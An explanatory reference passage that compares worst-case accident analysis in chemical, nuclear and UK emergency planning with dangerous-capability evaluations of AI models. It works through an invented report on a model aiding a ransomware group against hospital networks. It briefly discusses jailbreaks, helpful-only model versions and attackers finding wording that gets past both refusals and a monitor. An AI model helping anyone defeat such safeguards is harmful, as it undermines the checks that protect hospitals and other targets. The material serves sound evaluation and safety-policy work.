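But an accident worse than the prescribed worst case is possible. An earthquake might break all ten containers and release 20,000 pounds, yet the rule requires the plant to count only one. In other respects the scenario is very pessimistic, since a sound container will hardly ever empty in ten minutes in such unfavourable weather. The scenario is also not assigned a probability, so plants with old and new valves can report the same distance. That distance is a standard measure of how much harm a site could do, but it gives little information about how likely the harm is.

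Publishing such scenarios also carries a risk. In 1999 Congress restricted public access to them, partly because a searchable list of the most dangerous sites could have helped terrorists choose targets. People can still read the details in government reading rooms.

### The maximum credible accident

American nuclear regulators had used a standard worst case even earlier. By the end of the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission was judging proposed reactor sites by the "maximum credible accident", the most harmful accident its experts considered believable. In siting rules issued in 1962, the commission asked applicants to assume a large release of radioactive material from the reactor's core, with consequences at least as bad as those of any credible accident. For a water-cooled reactor, the assumed accident usually began with a break in the largest cooling pipe.

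The applicant then calculated the radiation dose outside the plant. A person standing at the edge of the site for the first two hours was allowed to receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, five times the current annual limit for nuclear workers. A site that failed needed more land around the reactor or better engineered safeguards.

The calculation assumed that the containment building would hold and leak only at the rate its designers specified. This left out the accident with by far the worst consequences, in which molten fuel or high pressure breaks the containment open. A 1957 study for the Commission estimated that a large uncontained release might kill 3,400 people, but the Commission considered such an event too improbable to use in licensing.

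The Atomic Energy Commission took the same approach to impact statements after NEPA, sorting accidents into nine classes and telling applicants that they didn't need to discuss Class 9, which covered several safety systems failing in succession. Yost recounts that the Commission and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, long maintained that such an accident was too improbable to consider.

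In March 1979 an accident of this class happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It started when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, not with a break in the largest pipe. A relief valve then stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and nobody died. In 1980 the regulator began requiring impact statements to consider accidents of this severity.

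The maximum credible accident was a useful design tool, since a plant built to survive it could survive many smaller ones. But it assumed that planning for the most dramatic single failure would cover everything else. Small failures and human mistakes can combine into something worse, and experts could easily dismiss a combination they had never seen as incredible. In nuclear licensing, "credible" described the accident, so an event judged too unlikely was left out of the analysis. The 1986 NEPA rule applied the word to the evidence, which allowed an agency to analyse a very unlikely accident if it understood how the accident could happen.

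### The reasonable worst-case scenario

The British government uses a looser standard to plan for national emergencies. Its National Risk Register, first published in 2008, describes dangers such as floods, attacks and pandemics, mostly through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of an event after officials exclude highly unlikely variations. Officials estimate each scenario's likelihood and impact, and public bodies use the results to decide how many hospital beds, generators or rescue teams they might need.

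This suits planning because no government can prepare for every disaster, and preparing only for the average flood would leave it unprepared for a bad one. But officials have no fixed formula like the EPA's for deciding which variations are too unlikely to consider. They also have to choose a single scenario to represent a whole family of events.

The choice mattered for pandemics. The 2017 register warned that pandemic influenza could make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. For other new infectious diseases, it described several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19, which belonged to the second group, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. That death toll was within the register's range for influenza, but planners who focused on influenza gave too little thought to measures such as mass testing and contact tracing.

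In July 2024 the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that the government stop relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each kind of risk and assess a wider range. In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality had similarly asked American agencies to describe a range of events along with the worst.

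## What impact assessment can and cannot lend to model evaluation

An evaluator who tests a model for dangerous capabilities and an engineer who assesses a chemical plant both have to describe harm that hasn't happened, and both tend to work for an organisation that wants to go ahead with the project. These similarities raise the question of how much of the engineer's method the evaluator can use.

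Several writers have compared AI assessment with environmental assessment, mostly for other purposes. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, proposed that public agencies examine their automated decision systems through a process "similar to an environmental impact assessment". Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) studied the history of impact assessment to see how such proposals might work, and Selbst, in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, considered how to fit these assessments to the way technology firms operate. IAPS's *AI relevant regulatory precedents*, a think tank's search for useful case studies, includes the EPA. No published source seems to apply the worst-case rules to elicitation in dangerous-capability evaluations, so the comparison below is this reference's own.

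### Six elements compared

The column on impact statements follows the Council on Environmental Quality's 1986 rule, which no longer binds agencies.

| Element | Environmental impact statement | EPA chemical accident rules | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event assessed | Harm from a proposed federal action | Release of a toxic or flammable substance | Harm that somebody could do with the model's help |
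| What limits its size | Physical facts where there are any, such as a tanker's cargo | Contents of the largest single vessel or pipe | The actor, access, budget and period that the evaluator assumes |
| Safeguards counted | No fixed list | Passive only in the worst case, active ones too in the alternative | The evaluator chooses |
| Evidence that admits a scenario | Credible scientific evidence | None for the worst case, which the rules prescribe | A threat model that the developer finds credible |
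| Who reviews it | Other agencies, the public and the courts | Regulators | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| What the result decides | Nothing by itself | What to prepare for | Whether the model needs stronger safeguards |

The difference in the last row affects how much harm an exaggerated worst case can do. NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option, although Harvard EELP's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* notes that the process has changed many decisions. An agency that exaggerates a worst case therefore mostly adds unnecessary pages to its review. But a developer's score can trigger restrictions directly, so exaggeration may deprive network defenders of a useful tool.

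Review is weaker in AI than in either of the other columns. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) points out that agencies had to respond formally to every comment on an impact statement, even those outside their remit. A developer could similarly publish its reviewers' objections with its answers. The paper also warns that some statements ended up justifying projects instead of holding agencies to their predictions, and an evaluation report could have the same problem.

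### An invented report with two scores

Four practices carry over well, as the hospital example can show. Suppose the developer has repeated its test with a hundred attempts per network and is now writing the report.

The developer should have fixed its assumptions before the first run. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sensibly recommends identifying the decision first, then the threat model, then the ability the attacker needs from the model, and then the score at which that ability becomes dangerous. Here the developer has to decide whether to release the model with ordinary safeguards. The attacker is the three-person ransomware group, with API accounts and $20,000 to spend on the model over three months. At $5 a run, that buys 4,000 runs, or a hundred on each of the forty simulated networks. The threshold is twenty networks. If the developer set the budget after seeing the scores,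 it could pick one that kept the model below twenty.

Chemical plant operators have less freedom because the EPA sets the wind speed and release time. They must also record their assumptions and their reasons for choosing each scenario, according to the rule text published by the compliance company J. J. Keller.

The developer then reports a realistic score beside the worst case.

| | Realistic scenario | Worst case |
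|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Customer version, with published jailbreaks | Helpful-only version |
| Scaffold | A popular public one | The best public one |
| Attempts per network | Up to 100, ending when the developer closes the group's accounts | 100 |
| Safeguards counted | Refusals, monitoring, account closures and secure weights | Secure weights |
| Networks solved | 9 of 40 | 17 of 40 |

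The developer should use the worst-case score to decide which safeguards the model needs, because refusals and monitoring are among those safeguards. If it allows for a gain of two networks before the next test, the worst case comes to nineteen. The developer can then release the model with ordinary safeguards for three months, with very little room for error. The gap of eight networks between the worst-case and realistic scores shows how much the developer relies on refusals and account closures, and so how much protection it could lose if a new jailbreak spreads.

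A developer could make the realistic scenario look harmless by imagining a group that gives up after one refusal. The EPA guards against something similar. According to the EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios*, a wastewater plant whose chlorine scrubber would keep every dangerous release on site must still analyse and document an alternative scenario. The operator must also consider the plant's accidents over the past five years. A developer could likewise base its realistic scenario on what it learned from accounts it banned.

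In the worst case, the developer counts only safeguards that the group cannot remove. This is harder to judge for an AI model than for a chemical plant. A concrete wall holds back chlorine whoever caused the leak, but an AI safeguard may stop one attacker and not another. The ransomware group can't fine-tune the model because it can't steal the weights. A state might steal them, and the developer could then count no safeguards.

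The EPA lets operators count one human safeguard in the worst case, a limit on how full they keep a vessel. The EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* explains that such limits had proved reliable and that the agency wanted to encourage them. But operators must still use the largest amount the vessel would ever hold, including anything staff might add during an emergency. A developer might want to count a cap of 500 runs per account in the same way. It would need to show that the cap holds and consider how many accounts the group could open. With ten accounts, the group could make 5,000 runs, which is more than it can afford, so the cap would not lower the worst-case score.

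The report should also disclose what the developer doesn't know. But the developer should first obtain any essential information whose cost isn't exorbitant, as the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) required of agencies. Suppose nobody has checked whether the simulated networks are as hard to break into as real hospitals' networks. The developer could pay security testers $100,000 to attempt both, with the hospitals' permission. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford that, so it should pay for the comparison instead of just reporting that it hasn't been done.

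The developer could not find out at any price how well a state could do with stolen weights and secret data. It should therefore follow the rest of the 1986 procedure by stating the gap, explaining that the score of seventeen doesn't cover such a state, summarising the existing evidence (such as the small gains from fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking), and giving an estimate using methods that other experts accept.

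### Where the analogy fails

A container that holds 2,000 pounds of chlorine can't release more than that, but the developer can't measure anything that limits a model's abilities in the same way. The developer knows the number of parameters, and at the estimate of 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters could store about 30 gigabytes of facts. That doesn't show whether the model can break into a server, especially if it can also look things up. The budget in the invented report limits the attacker's effort, which is a poor substitute because a better method can achieve more with the same effort.

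Attackers can also combine models. A ransomware group, for example, can use one model to find a flaw and another to write the exploit. The EPA treats two vessels joined by a closed valve as separate, so the operator counts only the larger one, but nothing comparable separates models. The developer could test its model together with others, though it can't test every combination.

MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a related comparison with nuclear power. Operators have to understand a plant's mechanisms so well, and build in so much redundancy, that they can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. AI developers understand much less about why a model can or can't do a task.

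Unlike accidents, people adapt to safeguards. Suppose refusals and monitoring each miss one harmful request in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both miss one request in 10,000, and a group that sends 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of getting one through. But the group can look for wording that defeats both. If it finds a prompt that gets past the monitor whenever it gets past the refusals, both miss one request in a hundred, and the group is almost certain to get one through.

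Chemical plants face intelligent attackers too, which is why Congress restricted access to their worst-case scenarios. A saboteur can choose a windless night and break all ten chlorine containers, which would be worse than the EPA's scenario, but the release still cannot exceed the total stock of 20,000 pounds.

The model may also adapt. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this undermines the usual engineering calculation. An engineer can estimate how often a power grid will fail by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. A neural network doesn't divide cleanly into parts, there is little history of failures to learn from, and the system may fail in ways that nobody included in the analysis.

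The two kinds of assessment also go out of date at different rates. If the plant keeps the same containers and surroundings, the distance its operator calculated last year is still roughly right. The developer's figure of seventeen goes out of date whenever somebody publishes a better scaffold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one response, a buffer that allows for a year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting plus some further training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to make its safety argument again. The developer can see when public methods pass that point, but a criminal group may keep its methods secret.

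Nobody can recall model weights after their release, whereas a plant manager can empty the containers after a worrying new analysis and a port can turn supertankers away. The Frontier Model Forum therefore lists the reversibility of a deployment as a factor in when a developer should test. Environmental assessment also deals with irreversible harm, such as a dam permanently destroying a valley, but a released model is unusual because the worst case can keep getting worse after the decision. If the developer in the example published its weights, it would lose the only safeguard in its worst-case column, and the score of seventeen would no longer describe the worst case.

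### The dispute over speculative scenarios

The argument over the 1978 rule has a close equivalent in AI, because some companies already exclude scenarios they don't find credible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists "a credible pathway to extreme harm" as one feature of risks that suit company frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quote a framework that covers only risks that are "plausible", have an identifiable causal pathway, and are "net new".

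Critics can object that such a test excludes the abilities that matter most, because there may be no direct evidence of a latent ability until somebody elicits it. A developer that elicits poorly will find less evidence and have fewer scenarios to consider. The reasoning can also become circular. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist item warning about evaluations that support a claim of inability when their designers assumed from the start that AI systems lacked the ability.

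Supporters can reply that evidence of a possible event can be credible even if nobody has seen one happen. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis"*, a law review article, recounts that the supertanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than ten million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989, while the Supreme Court was preparing its ruling that worst-case analysis was not compulsory. The spill overwhelmed the clean-up. The 1986 test would have covered such a spill, since people already knew that tankers could run aground and how much oil they carried.

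Evidence about a model can be indirect in the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. For example, an evaluator who has seen a model use two hacking skills separately has a credible reason to consider an attack that combines them.

This reply is weaker for an ability with no precedent. The 1986 rule relied on methods that scientists generally accept, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI. If experts can't agree on a method, a developer can dismiss almost any new scenario as speculation.

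Without a test for which scenarios count, though, a critic can always make the worst case worse. Someone who opposes the hospital developer's release could suppose that the ransomware group has a better scaffold, then a second model, then an accomplice on the hospital's staff. Each addition is possible, and eventually the group succeeds in the scenario. Two developers with identical scores could then make opposite decisions only because one had a more inventive critic.

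Needless restrictions also do harm. Suppose ordinary access to the model would let 900 hospitals find and fix security flaws three months sooner, which would prevent attacks on 1% of them. Restricting the model would then allow nine attacks. Suppose also that releasing the model would enable 50 attacks if it has a certain unproven ability. On average, the restriction prevents more attacks than it allows only if the chance that the model has this ability is above 18% (9 ÷ 50). A purely speculative scenario gives the developer no way to tell whether that chance is 1% or 50%.

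A rough estimate may be enough here. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there is too little data for a precise probability. If experts can defend a range of 1% to 10%, the developer has reason not to restrict the model. A range of 10% to 100% wouldn't settle whether to restrict it, but would show that more testing is worthwhile.

People who worry about catastrophes can answer that a much larger possible harm justifies restriction at a lower probability. If the ability would do as much harm as 100,000 hospital attacks, restriction is worthwhile at a chance of only 0.009%, and no evaluation can rule out a chance that small. This is a serious argument for caution, but it also makes the stopping problem worse, because anyone who can imagine a large enough catastrophe could justify any restriction, however weak the evidence.

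A developer can lift a restriction next month but can't recall released weights, so defenders of speculative scenarios can also argue that mistakes of caution are easier to correct. But lifting the restriction wouldn't undo the nine attacks in the example, and a hospital that loses its patient records in the meantime may never recover them.

A regulator could avoid much of this dispute by prescribing the worst case, as the EPA does. Setting the same actor, budget and period for every developer would at least be consistent, though the regulator might choose the wrong actor.

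A reasonable compromise is to match the response to the evidence. A scenario with no evidence behind it could justify another test, or a short delay before a developer publishes weights. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* encourages developers to look for such scenarios, with a checklist that suggests including at least one threat that nobody is discussing in the literature. A lasting restriction should require evidence, even if indirect, of how the harm could happen.

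*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests that the tests supplying this evidence should detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, relate closely to the risk in question and follow the standards of measurement science. The paper leaves how far a test must meet each criterion to case-by-case judgement, with advice from scientists. The developer should not make that judgement alone, because it benefits from holding alarming evidence to a higher standard than reassuring evidence.

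### Risk thresholds

AI developers and researchers have borrowed more from nuclear power, aviation and other safety-critical industries than from NEPA. Their documents use several tools that are relevant to the same problems.

A risk threshold is the maximum acceptable risk, expressed as a likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely. AI companies more often use capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as a common element of twelve companies' policies.

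Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply. A developer that states in advance how much risk it will accept will find it harder to justify accepting more later. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a limit gives the developer a reason to underestimate the risk. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on those when making decisions.

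Suppose a regulator accepts at most one extra successful hospital attack a year, and 50 groups of the kind in the report each attempt one. To stay within that limit, the model must raise each group's chance of success by no more than two percentage points. The hospital developer could then set its threshold at the score on the simulated networks that corresponds to that increase. This calculation gives a reason for choosing twenty networks over thirty, but it depends on knowing how simulated success translates into real success.

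Very small limits are even harder to use. An illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues treats a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. By the rule of thumb for repeated failures, supporting that limit directly would take 30 million years without such an event. A developer would instead have to multiply several estimates, such as how many people try, how often the model supplies the missing skill, how often the attack works and how often it kills that many. If each of these four estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

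### Safety cases

In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise, whereas an agency under NEPA only had to show that it had considered the harm. A safety case also has to include its scope and assumptions, so the actor, budget and expiry date from the invented report would fit naturally in one.

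Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. Safety engineers develop a case throughout a system's life, from design to retirement. AI researchers have mostly written theirs about deployment, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and for which testing is only one part of the safety argument. They warn that a document written to confirm a decision can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic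 exercise that changes nothing.

Their objection also applies to worst-case analysis. The record of safety cases in other industries is a reason to trust AI safety cases only if the techniques behind that record carry over too. Likewise, a developer that uses the term "worst case" without specifying an actor and a budget cannot cite the chemical industry's experience as support.

### As low as reasonably practicable

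Koessler and colleagues also describe ways of judging risk that don't depend on a single limit, such as requiring a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This generally means that a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth. British nuclear regulation combines the principle with numerical limits. A risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must meet the ALARP standard.

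This would help with a weakness of capability thresholds. With a threshold of twenty networks, the hospital developer has to strengthen its safeguards at twenty but not at nineteen. Under ALARP, it would have to add cheap protections at a score of seventeen, such as closer monitoring of accounts that run network scans all night. It could leave out an expensive protection, such as checking every customer's identity in person, if the checks would reduce the risk only slightly.

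ALARP still requires an estimate of how much each safeguard reduces the risk, and that estimate can be wrong for all the same reasons as a capability score. "Reasonably practicable" also leaves room for argument about cost, and the developer usually knows most about its own costs. An outside reviewer would need to see those figures along with the two scores.
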